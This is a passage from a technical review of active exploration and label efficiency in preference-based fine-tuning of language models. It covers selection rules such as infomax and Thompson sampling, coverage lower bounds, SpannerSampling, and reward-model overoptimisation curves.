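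3. The simulated rater chooses one response. It is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.
4. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels. The language model then trains on the reward model's predictions, both for these prompts and for another 64 that get no labels.

In the last step, training pushes up the log-probability of a response in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

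where p is the predicted chance that the response beats another one. A response that should win 70% of the time gets a push of 0.2, and its opponent gets −0.2. The small constant ε is what Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". If it were 0.05, the pushes would be 0.25 and −0.15.

Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a while, but then the model's performance collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a worse model. A plausible explanation is that, without the nudge, training suppresses the losing response as strongly as it promotes the winning one. As with DPO, the probability taken from the losing response can then end up on text that no rater has seen. The nudge makes training favour responses that the model actually writes.

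The group also changed the KL penalty to hold the model near a moving average of its own recent weights instead of near the starting model. Because this reference moves with the model, the exact solution for the best policy no longer describes where training ends up. Small steps can then add up, which they must if the model is to pass the starting model's limits. But nothing pulls the model back if the reward model pushes it in the wrong direction over many steps.

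This method produced the tenfold reduction in labels compared with offline training. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the language model directly on labels, without a reward model, but the results were not competitive with their online method.

### How much of the gain comes from exploration

Asghari and colleagues tested two intermediate methods that help separate the benefit of exploration from the benefit of online training. Periodic training collects 25,600 labels at a time and retrains both models after each round. Plain online training updates the models after every batch and uses the nudge. It also samples 16 candidates, but it sends raters two of them chosen at random.

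In the group's plot of win rates against the number of labels, both did much better than offline training, and infomax did better still. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, describes the simpler methods as helping but not matching infomax. At 20,000 labels, periodic training has not yet retrained, so plain online training is the relevant comparison.

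Infomax differs from plain online training in how it chooses pairs and in the small network that turns the language model's output into a score. Asghari and colleagues tried infomax's larger version of this network in their other methods and it didn't help, so most of the difference between the two curves should come from exploration. This is good evidence that choosing pairs by uncertainty improves on online training alone, but they don't report a separate multiple for exploration.

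### The projected thousandfold gain

To project further, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate over the starting model with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, fitted separately for offline training and for exploration. For any positive b, the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. The formula can't represent a method that levels off, as every method did in 2024.

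Setting the two fitted win rates equal gives

offline labels needed = constant × (labels with exploration)^k

where k is the ratio of the two values of b. If 20,000 labels match 200,000 and a million match a billion, k must be about 2.2. Every tenfold increase in labels for the exploring method would then be worth a 150-fold increase for the offline one. The projection is very sensitive to this number. If k were 1.5 from 20,000 labels onwards, a million labels would match about 71 million, a gain of 71. If k were 1, the gain would stay at ten.

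Win rates will probably also stop short of 100%, because some prompts have short answers that the starting model already gets right, such as the question about the drinking-water comment. No response can beat a correct one-word answer by much. If 5% of prompts were like this, with an even chance of winning on each, the win rate could not exceed 97.5%. Once either method levels off, a ratio of labels is no longer a sensible measure of the gain from exploration. The gain becomes infinite if offline training levels off first, since no number of labels lets it match exploration, and if exploration is the first to level off, extra labels no longer improve its win rate.

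The simulated rater that supplied the labels also graded the results. The grading used new prompts, which guards against memorised answers but not against the rater's consistent mistakes. For example, if the rater overrates confident answers, a method that learns its preferences faster also learns that mistake faster and gets a higher grade for it. The tenfold figure therefore measures how quickly a model learns to produce answers that this rater scores highly. The Weekly Salt considers the local result solid but also warns about the extrapolation and the use of a single simulator.

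### Why infomax worked in 2026

DeepMind's group built its 2026 method on infomax, even though infomax had done worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The results don't strictly conflict, because in 2026 the group compared infomax with random pairs and not with double Thompson sampling, which might still have done better.

Several changes would have helped infomax, though. In 2024, Gemini Nano kept producing the same kinds of poor response, and infomax could keep using labels on them. In 2026, training made poor responses rarer, leaving fewer to ask about. Knowledge about poor responses had also become more useful, because the 2026 language model trained on both the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 candidates, while the 2024 ensemble only had to find the best of 100. The smaller pool also offers fewer outlier pairs, since 16 candidates form only 120 pairs and 100 candidates form 4,950.

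Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish between learning from live users and learning from paid annotators. A company that learns from its live users has to show them two good responses, because they came for an answer, and double Thompson sampling suits that setting. It can show paid annotators any responses, however bad, as long as the model learns something from the labels. The paper criticises the 2024 DeepMind study for evaluating a rule designed for live users as if the company were paying annotators.

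That would make infomax the natural choice for DeepMind's experiments, but it can't explain the change, because infomax lost under the same kind of grading in 2024. Liu and colleagues also report that pure information-seeking is not the best rule even for paid labelling. Their method, SEA, combines the two ideas by picking one response by Thompson sampling and then pairing it with the response that makes the members disagree most about which of the two is better. In the table of five candidates, it would compare C with either A or B.

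### What other groups found

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of selection rules. Thirty open models wrote candidate responses, an ensemble helped choose one pair per prompt, and a language model judged each pair. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels, and separately trained a reward model on the same labels. The table shows the improvement in percentage points, as an average over four benchmarks for the language model and on one benchmark for the reward model.

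| Selection rule | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Infomax | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling both did worse than random selection for the language model. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often paired two strong answers, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. Their own two rules are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the response that one randomly drawn ensemble member scores highest with the response that a second drawn member scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly win by a wide margin.

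DeltaQwen treats an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it needs no ensemble or labels. It produced the best language model in the table. Part of the benefit in this experiment evidently comes from learning to write like stronger models. A developer whose model is already the strongest can't benefit in this way.

These results conflict with DeepMind's approach less than they appear to, because the pairs that teach a reward model the most need not be the ones that a language model should learn from. For the reward model, infomax scored 1.9 points above random selection, just inside the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to noise. The harm came when DPO trained the language model on the same pairs that infomax had chosen for labelling. Asghari and colleagues mostly separate the choice of pairs for labelling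 from the choice of pairs for training the language model. They use infomax for the first, but three quarters of the comparisons that train the language model pair high-scoring candidates with low-scoring ones.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection in online DPO. The active rule first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Across several judges and four models of up to seven billion parameters, it did not consistently raise win rates over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was stability. With one judge, random selection lowered a small Gemma model's score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while the active rule left the score unchanged.

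That is a reason not to assume that any clever rule beats random selection, but it doesn't test DeepMind's method, which uses an ensemble. Oh and colleagues used a single model's estimate of its own preferences, which can't distinguish uncertainty from too little training from uncertainty because two responses are about equally good.

Singhal and colleagues provide the most favourable independent evidence. Their method, AERO, samples 20 candidates per prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are scattered, AERO chooses a pair much as SEA does and sends it to the rater. If the members mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label itself. The language model is trained on the ensemble's labels, but the ensemble is not, because it would then be learning from its own guesses.

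The group compared AERO with online DPO, so the advantage of training online does not inflate the result. It also evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge did not supply the training labels. The scores below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.9 (64,000 labels) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |
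| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |

AERO used about half as many labels as online DPO and scored higher each time. The eight-billion-parameter results come from a single run, and Singhal and colleagues don't claim a clear win over SEA on the smallest model. In a control experiment, they sent the same share of prompts to the rater but chose them at random. AERO beat this control in all three paired runs, so asking less often doesn't by itself explain the gain. Using half the labels and scoring a few points higher is a real advantage, but much smaller than a factor of 1,000.

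### Choosing for variety instead

A developer can also look for useful pairs without any reward model. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sample up to 128 responses and choose two for labelling by their text alone. Their rule measures the similarity between responses with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. It then picks the pair with the highest

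(average similarity of each response to all the candidates, summed over the pair) − λ × (similarity of the two to each other)

The average similarity stands in for quality, assuming that a response resembling many others is probably good. The other term rewards variety, and λ sets its strength. This method works from the first label, when an ensemble has not yet learned anything.

Jinnai and Honda tested their rule by training a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO. One reward model supplied the labels and two others graded the results. According to one grader, random pairs gave a win rate of 57% to 58% over the starting model, and the rule gave 60% at λ = 1. At λ = 0, with no reward for variety, the rule gave 55%, worse than random pairs. Labelling all 128 responses to every prompt gave 67% but took 64 times as many annotations. The rule at λ = 1 therefore achieved about a quarter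 of that improvement over random pairs without extra annotations.

The quality term is a problem for anyone hoping to find an ingenious answer, since such an answer probably resembles few others. Suppose that typical candidates have a similarity of m to one another and that one outlier has a lower similarity, s, to all of them. With many candidates, pairing the outlier with a typical response scores higher than pairing two typical ones by

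(λ − 1) × (m − s)

So the rule favours the outlier only if λ is above 1. Even then, it favours a nonsensical response as strongly as a brilliant one, because both are unlike the other responses. An ensemble does better here once it has some labels, because it can learn which unusual features raters dislike and stop selecting responses that have them.

### No tests with human raters

Models did the rating in all of these experiments. Singhal and colleagues say that noisy or real human feedback still needs to be tested. DeepMind's 2024 simulator did include some noise. It agreed with real people's recorded choices about 75% of the time, and when given the same question twice, it repeated its answer only 62% of the time on average. But its noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward models learning from it assumed the same formula. People also get tired, misread long answers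 and differ in taste. A rule that selects for disagreement may send them an unusual share of hard comparisons, on which they are least reliable.

Saving labels would be more valuable with human raters, because their time costs more than a model's. The extra computation need not be a serious obstacle, since Asghari and colleagues' method can generate fewer responses in total than offline training. Under the published recipe, it generates roughly 640,000 responses and uses 20,000 labels, while offline training generates about 800,000 responses and uses 200,000 labels.

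Waiting for labels may be harder to avoid. Their method updates after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds. A simulated rater answers almost at once, but if people needed an hour for each batch, the process would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. If they needed a day, it would take more than ten months. Larger batches would shorten the wait, but the ensemble would then choose more pairs before learning from any of them, and many of those pairs might cover the same gap in its knowledge.

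## The view that the starting model limits what exploration can find

The selection methods in the previous section need fewer labels but require generating more responses. People who think the starting model sets the limit base their argument on this requirement, because the rarer the desired response is, the more responses must be generated to find it.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, made the case precise by counting labels and samples separately. They proved that deliberate exploration can reduce the number of labels to one that doesn't depend on how rare the best responses are, but that in the worst case no method in their framework can do the same for samples. Dylan Foster also co-invented XPO, so the paper is better read as adding a sampling requirement that XPO's guarantee leaves out than as rebutting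 XPO.

### Counting samples as well as labels

In this framework, a learning algorithm can draw a response from the starting model or an adjusted version of it, and can request a label for a response. Each label is a numerical score rather than a choice between two responses, although Foster and colleagues explain how to adapt their method to choices.

Their measure of rarity is the coverage coefficient,

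C = the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y) over all prompts and responses

where π₀ is the starting model and π* is the best policy under the KL penalty. It is roughly the number of responses that someone would have to draw from the starting model before a high-reward one turned up.

The excellent response from the first section starts with a probability of one in a million and has a reward 1 higher than everything else. At β = 0.05, the best policy gives it a probability of 99.8%, so C is about 998,000. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives it about 2%, and C is about 21,600. In general, C can't exceed exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

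The mathematics concerns a simplified language model called the linear softmax policy. Each response has a fixed list of d numbers, its features, similar to those a real model with frozen lower layers would compute. Training adjusts only d weights. This multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(s/β), where s is the weighted sum of the response's features, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

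The table shows what each of three methods requires, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The developer will accept a policy that falls short of the best one by at most ε.

| Method | Labels | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least min(C, exp(R/β)) in the worst case | Same as labels |
| XPO | d²/ε² | Two per round, but with no known efficient way to fit the model |
| SpannerSampling | R²d² / (β × min(ε, β)) | C × (R²/β²) × labels² |

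SpannerSampling is Foster and colleagues' own method. C is absent from its label count but remains in its sample count, and their lower bound shows that some such dependence is unavoidable. They summarise the bound as

samples ≥ constant × min(C, exp(R/β))

The theorem they prove is slightly weaker. For rewards between 0 and 1, an algorithm must either request a number of labels equal to at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or draw at least

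constant × min(C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2))

samples. The 2 in the middle exponent matters. At β = 0.05, exp(1/(2β)) is about 22,000, so the theorem doesn't establish that a one-in-a-million response needs a million samples. It does so, up to the constant, for β below about 0.036, if there are enough features.

### One hidden response

The proof uses a single prompt, to which the starting model nearly always gives a useless response and very occasionally gives an excellent one. The excellent response has a feature vector of length 1 that points in an unknown direction in d dimensions, and every other response has a feature vector of zero.

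The algorithm can steer the model in any direction, which multiplies the excellent response's probability by up to exp(s/β), where s is the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the correct one. At β = 0.05, steering in exactly the correct direction multiplies the probability by 485 million before rescaling. A typical random direction in 8,000 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.01 and multiplies it by about 1.25. The useless responses give no information about the correct direction because their features are all zero.

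That leaves two ways to find the excellent response. The algorithm can try directions until one is nearly right, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, or it can draw from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about C draws. Both ways need very few labels, because once the response has appeared, the algorithm can get the right direction from its features and confirm with one label that the response is good.

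XPO found the rare response quickly in Xie and colleagues' example because training could produce only two models, so rejecting the starting model left only one. Here, rejecting the starting model leaves every direction in thousands of dimensions still possible.

### How SpannerSampling works

SpannerSampling accepts the cost of drawing about C responses and tries to waste as few labels on them as possible. It works as follows.

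1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the starting model and compute the difference between the two responses' features.
2. If the difference points in a direction that the labelled pairs do not yet cover, request labels for that pair and move to the next prompt.
3. Fit a reward, a weighted sum of features, to all the labels.
4. Draw one response from the starting model and another from a distribution tilted towards high predicted reward. Label both, refit the reward and repeat this step with a new prompt.
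5. Return one of the tilted distributions, chosen at random.

The test in step 2 is a standard formula from linear regression. It scores the novelty of a feature difference v as

vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs already labelled. Suppose that there are two features, the multiple is 1, and the nine labelled pairs all have the difference (1, 0). Another pair like them scores 0.1, while a pair with the difference (0, 1) scores 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would skip any number of further pairs of the familiar kind and label the new one. After enough labels in each of the d directions, nothing passes the threshold. Drawing ten times as many responses then adds computation but hardly any labels.

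Step 4 uses rejection sampling, which needs no retraining. The algorithm draws responses from the starting model and keeps each one with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/β). In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.05, an ideal version would draw about a million responses for each one it kept. A badly wrong reward estimate could require far more. SpannerSampling prevents this by treating the predicted reward gap as zero whenever the comparison lies outside the labelled directions. Unlike XPO, it does not assume that unfamiliar responses are good.

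The end product is still the starting model, with a filter on its output, and each answer takes on the order of C draws. To avoid that computation, a developer would presumably have to train another model to imitate the filtered answers.

The guarantee is also very loose. With 100 features, a reward range of 1, β and ε both at 0.05 and C at a million, the formulas in the table give four million labels and about 6 × 10²¹ samples. These are upper bounds, so the method might need far fewer. When Foster and colleagues say that SpannerSampling matches their lower bound, they mean that the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with C, not that the two bounds are close.

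*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies the same novelty score to real models. The method draws a large pool of answers to each question and repeatedly picks the one that differs most from those already picked. It represents each answer by averaging the model's last-layer activations over the answer and compressing them to 512 numbers. Tuyls and colleagues measured efficiency by how many answers a correctness checker had to examine before reaching a right one. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method improved efficiency by more than 50% over random sampling on three of the mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. As the theory predicts, the method reduces the number of checks but not the computation. Tuyls and colleagues point out that the model must still generate the whole pool.

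### Why a better training objective may not be enough

XPO explores only through the model that its altered loss produces. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can always use few labels and also run quickly, whatever loss it uses. The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve.

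The proof builds such a puzzle into the features. Each response stands for a clause, a short list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the best weights encode an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A model in the family gives nearly all its probability to one useless response unless its weights already satisfy a large share of the clauses. A method would therefore have to solve the puzzle before it could train a model that explores usefully, and samples from the models it can easily reach would provide almost no information about the solution.

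This difficulty is separate from rarity. The theorem allows running time to grow polynomially with exp(1/β), which is at least as large as C when rewards span a range of 1. A training-time method can therefore fail even with enough running time for SpannerSampling to succeed. Xie and colleagues had left open whether XPO can be carried out efficiently. For linear softmax policies, the theorem shows that no algorithm can do so in every case if the conjecture is true.

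The theorem does not apply to SpannerSampling, which draws responses from the starting model and discards the useless ones, because this produces a distribution that no choice of weights could. For the same reason, the theorem does not rule out infomax and double Thompson sampling, which select from a pool of candidates. It restricts only how a method produces the responses it sends for labelling, and the final model can take any form.

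### Exploring one step at a time

The discussion so far has treated each response as something to sample and judge as a whole. But a model that makes a mistake at step 15 of a proof could return to step 14 and try again.

Suppose an answer has 20 steps, and at each step the starting model makes the one good choice a tenth of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right in a single response is one in 10²⁰. At a billion responses a second, the expected wait for a correct one would be about 3,000 years. If a checker could confirm each step, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in total.

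Foster and colleagues capture the difference with a coverage coefficient for single steps, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for the next step to the starting model's. In this example it is 10, while the coefficient for whole responses is 10²⁰. They give a second algorithm that needs numbers of labels and samples that grow only polynomially in the relevant quantities, with the step-level coefficient replacing C. A step can be a single piece of text or something longer, such as a lemma. The algorithm must be able to resume from partial responses, which is easy with a language model.

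More surprisingly, the algorithm needs labels only on complete responses. It works backwards, learning to finish a response before learning to choose earlier steps. This seems impossible if only the complete 20-step answer earns reward, because the algorithm would have to get the first 19 steps right before it could learn anything about step 20.

The problem goes away under an extra assumption, that the best policy's choice at every step, relative to the starting model, follows from a weighted sum of that step's features. What the algorithm learns about finishing ordinary partial answers then carries over to the rare good ones. Foster and colleagues show that this stepwise assumption doesn't follow from the one they made for whole responses, even if the reward is a weighted sum of features. For example, a combination lock with 20 dials that opens only when all are right doesn't satisfy the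 stepwise assumption unless the features already encode the combination.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied a case close to the lock. Each prompt has one correct answer of N steps, with k options at each step, and the label says only whether the whole answer is right. In the worst case, the number of labels itself then grows in proportion to kᴺ, which is 10²⁰ in the example. If a label is available after every step, the number grows in proportion to N × k, which is 200. (Both figures leave out other factors that do not grow exponentially with N.)

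So the saving in labels that Foster and colleagues describe also depends on how much information the labels contain. When rewards are a weighted sum of features, a label on a mediocre answer contains information about better ones. Labels contain very little information when they only mark answers as right or wrong and almost every answer is wrong.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show that a few difficult prompts can largely determine how many labels are needed. If the prompts are ranked from lowest to highest by the probability that the starting model answers them correctly, the number of labels needed to bring the average error below 5% depends on the probability at the 5% mark, however good the model is on the rest. Labelling individual steps reduces this number, but only if a rater can recognise a good first step before seeing where it leads. The second section's argument about ten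 successive improvements depends on the same ability.

### Gaining and losing coverage

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) directly tested the role of coverage by fine-tuning models to make a particular target text more or less likely, then applying reinforcement learning that rewarded only the complete target. The starting probability strongly affected whether training succeeded. Models without coverage failed completely, including an unmodified eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. This supports the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning depends on coverage, which both camps already accept. The experiment used no deliberate exploration, so it can't show whether exploration would have helped.

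If coverage sets the limit, better pretraining could raise it. A single extreme response can make C enormous, so Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead measure the share of a good policy's responses that are at least N times rarer under the starting model. If that share is 5% for N = 1,000, then drawing about 1,000 responses and keeping the best will fall short by something on the order of 5%. They prove that ordinary next-word training improves this measure, and can improve it faster than the usual pretraining loss. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, though, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss continued to improve. The starting model with the lowest loss may therefore not have the best coverage.

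Training can also destroy the starting model's coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most reinforcement learning for language models. They construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet training makes it exponentially rare before it eventually recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the push on a response is proportional to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A good response that is already common can therefore gain probability faster than the best one, and the push on the best one weakens as the average rises. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow much improvement.

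The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to measure the KL penalty from the most recent model and to move that reference point repeatedly. DeepMind's moving reference in the 2026 experiment was a similar idea. If each stage reached its exact optimum, t stages at strength β would lead to

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)/β)

which is the solution for a fixed starting model at strength β/t. For the one-in-a-million response, the first stage at β = 0.1 would give a probability of about 2% and the second about 99.8%. Each stage is easier to learn than one large jump, but the destination is one that a smaller β would also have reached. The guarantee still needs a number of samples that grows with the starting model's average rarity of optimal responses, and every sample needs a reward. Huang and colleagues leave the question of when training can do more than amplify existing behaviour to future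 work.

### How binding the limit is

Xie and colleagues, who proposed XPO, could reply that this kind of lower bound shows only that at least one problem with a given coverage coefficient is hard, not that all such problems are. The ten successive improvements in the second section give a coefficient of about 10⁶⁰ for the final answer, yet learning them one at a time takes far fewer samples. The hidden-response proof leaves out intermediate answers and useful generalisation, as do Xie and colleagues' own examples against passive exploration.

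They could also say that samples are the right resource to use up. Foster and colleagues agree that labels are often scarcer than computation. If a response costs a hundredth of a cent to generate, a million of them cost $100, which may be worth paying for one important proof. Doing the same for each of 33,000 prompts would cost $3.3 million, unless what the model learned on some prompts helped with others. At 10²⁰ samples, a single prompt would cost $10 quadrillion. Poor coverage therefore raises the cost of exploration in proportion to how rare the desired response is, rather than setting an absolute limit, and exploring whole responses becomes unaffordable somewhere between those figures.

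The result on training objectives is easier to dispute. Neural networks often do well on problems that are intractable in the worst case, and real features are unlikely to encode a logic puzzle. But Xie and colleagues had already said that their guarantee assumes exact minimisation, and their small experiment gives no reason to think that ordinary training achieves it.

The sampling bound also has gaps. If d is 4,096, a typical width for a model's last layer, and β is 0.02, the term exp(β²d/2) is only about 2.3, and the bound is almost trivial. Fine-tuning a whole network adjusts billions of weights, which might correspond to a much larger d, but then the label guarantees, which grow with d², become useless. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuned networks behave like linear models, and they call the extension to nonlinear models perhaps the most important question they leave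 open.

The framework also assumes less access to the model than real developers have. An algorithm receives the features of the responses it draws but not their exact probabilities. Developers can compute the probability of any text they choose and inspect the network's weights. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities might provide extra information and that a similar lower bound would then be harder to prove.

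The positive results make a more favourable assumption than any of these, that labels are correct on average. Noisy raters are acceptable because repeated errors in both directions cancel out. But if raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, the fitted reward will favour it too, and drawing a million responses from the starting model gives the filter many chances to find such an answer. SpannerSampling's label count also gains a factor of exp(R) when the labels are choices instead of scores, for the same reason as XPO's does.

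## The view that errors in the reward model set the limit

Even if a developer could sample as many responses as the bounds in the previous section require, a reward model would still have to pick out the good ones, and a longer search is more likely to find bad responses that it scores too highly. On this view, improving the search without improving the reward model soon stops helping and may make the results worse.

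### How selection favours mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores 16 equally good responses, each with a random error of standard deviation 1. The errors are as likely to be negative as positive, but the developer keeps only the response with the highest score, which is the one whose error raised its score the most. On average, that score is about 1.8 too high. With 100 responses it is about 2.5 too high, and with a million about 4.9.

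Suppose that one of the responses really is better, by 1. Among 16 candidates it gets the top score about 26% of the time, among 100 about 8%, and among a million about once in 12,000 tries. To have an even chance among a million, it would need to be better by almost 5. So even if the ingenious idea in DeepMind's thought experiment is among a million candidates, it still has to outscore the response that the reward model overrates most.

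The same effect can occur in training, because Asghari and colleagues' 2026 method mostly pairs high-scoring candidates with low-scoring ones from a pool of 16. If all 16 were equally good and the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 1, the top and bottom scores would differ by about 3.5. The reward model would then predict a 97% chance that the top candidate beats the bottom one, even though the two are equally good.

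Random errors like these waste effort, but they don't make the model worse. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The highest-scoring of 16 is then about 1.2 better than average, compared with 1.8 under perfect scoring. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and error are normally distributed, the real share of the advantage is the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. They point out that if this were the only kind of error, a higher score would always mean higher true quality on average. In their experiments true quality eventually fell, so something else must have caused the decline.

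### Why unfamiliar responses make it worse

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. If the longer answer won every comparison in the labels, for example, the reward model would learn that longer is better, but the labels would not show where length stops helping. In other experiments, the group had seen optimised models give very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

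An error like this does more damage than a random one because a language model can learn a habit from it. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model can write longer answers to every prompt, whereas it could use an overrated sentence in only a few answers.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of the risk. Two responses have almost the same estimated reward, but the slightly higher estimate is much more uncertain. The other response is the more reasonable choice, yet ordinary preference training favors the one with the higher estimate. If that response turns out to be worse, choosing it while collecting labels wastes one comparison, whereas a finished model that chooses it gives users the bad answer.

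### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Measuring how true quality changes during training takes many human judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided that expense by letting a reward model define true quality. They used this "gold" model, which had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold score changed.

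They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. (For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.) Two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

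reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues interpret a as a measure of how much of the optimisation goes into real quality instead of random error, and b as a measure of how fast the reward model loses accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 responses.

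| Responses drawn | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

With these constants, the best of a million responses is slightly worse than the best of two. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

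Bigger reward models and more labels both raised the peak. But with fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that developers can't always use a bigger reward model, because reward models usually start from large pretrained language models. The KL penalty made reinforcement learning stop earlier on the same curve without raising it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

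One example from Gao and colleagues shows that the gold score is only another model's estimate of how good an answer is. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored the correct one, a sponge, highest. Among 100, it scored a tornado highest, well above the sponge, while the gold reward model scored the tornado much lower. Among 30,000, the small reward model's top answer was a pothole, and the gold reward model scored that above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any difference between the labels and what people actually want.

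### How slowly more labels raise the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the improvement over the starting model is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of labels, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, σ is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

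The bound depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In this setting the labels carry no information about any other response, so the developer can expect it to be only average. At best, the labels identify the best of the 2M, and the best of that many random draws is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the bound is 5.4σ for a million labels and 6.5σ for a billion, so a thousand times as many labels raises the bound by about a fifth.

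The other part of the formula gives the point at which to stop optimising, which is when K reaches about log(pM). Aouad and colleagues warn that going further risks overoptimisation. Making a one-in-a-million response nearly certain takes a KL divergence of about 13.8 (see the first section), which by this rule would need around a million relevant labels.

To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the labels and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation between reward models, while a straight line in M accounted for only about half. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

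This is good evidence that labels have sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of them. In the theory, labels carry no information about new responses, but every test response in the experiment was new, so all of the improvement came from generalisation. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M, without the square root, fitted almost as well.

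More importantly for exploration, the theory assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose the next pair. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Deliberate exploration might therefore beat the bound. But the formula is also a reason to interpret large savings in labels carefully, because the curve is so flat that a small difference in quality corresponds to a huge difference in the number of labels. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels, the tenfold range of DeepMind's result, raises the bound by only about 10%.

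### The same curve without a separate reward model

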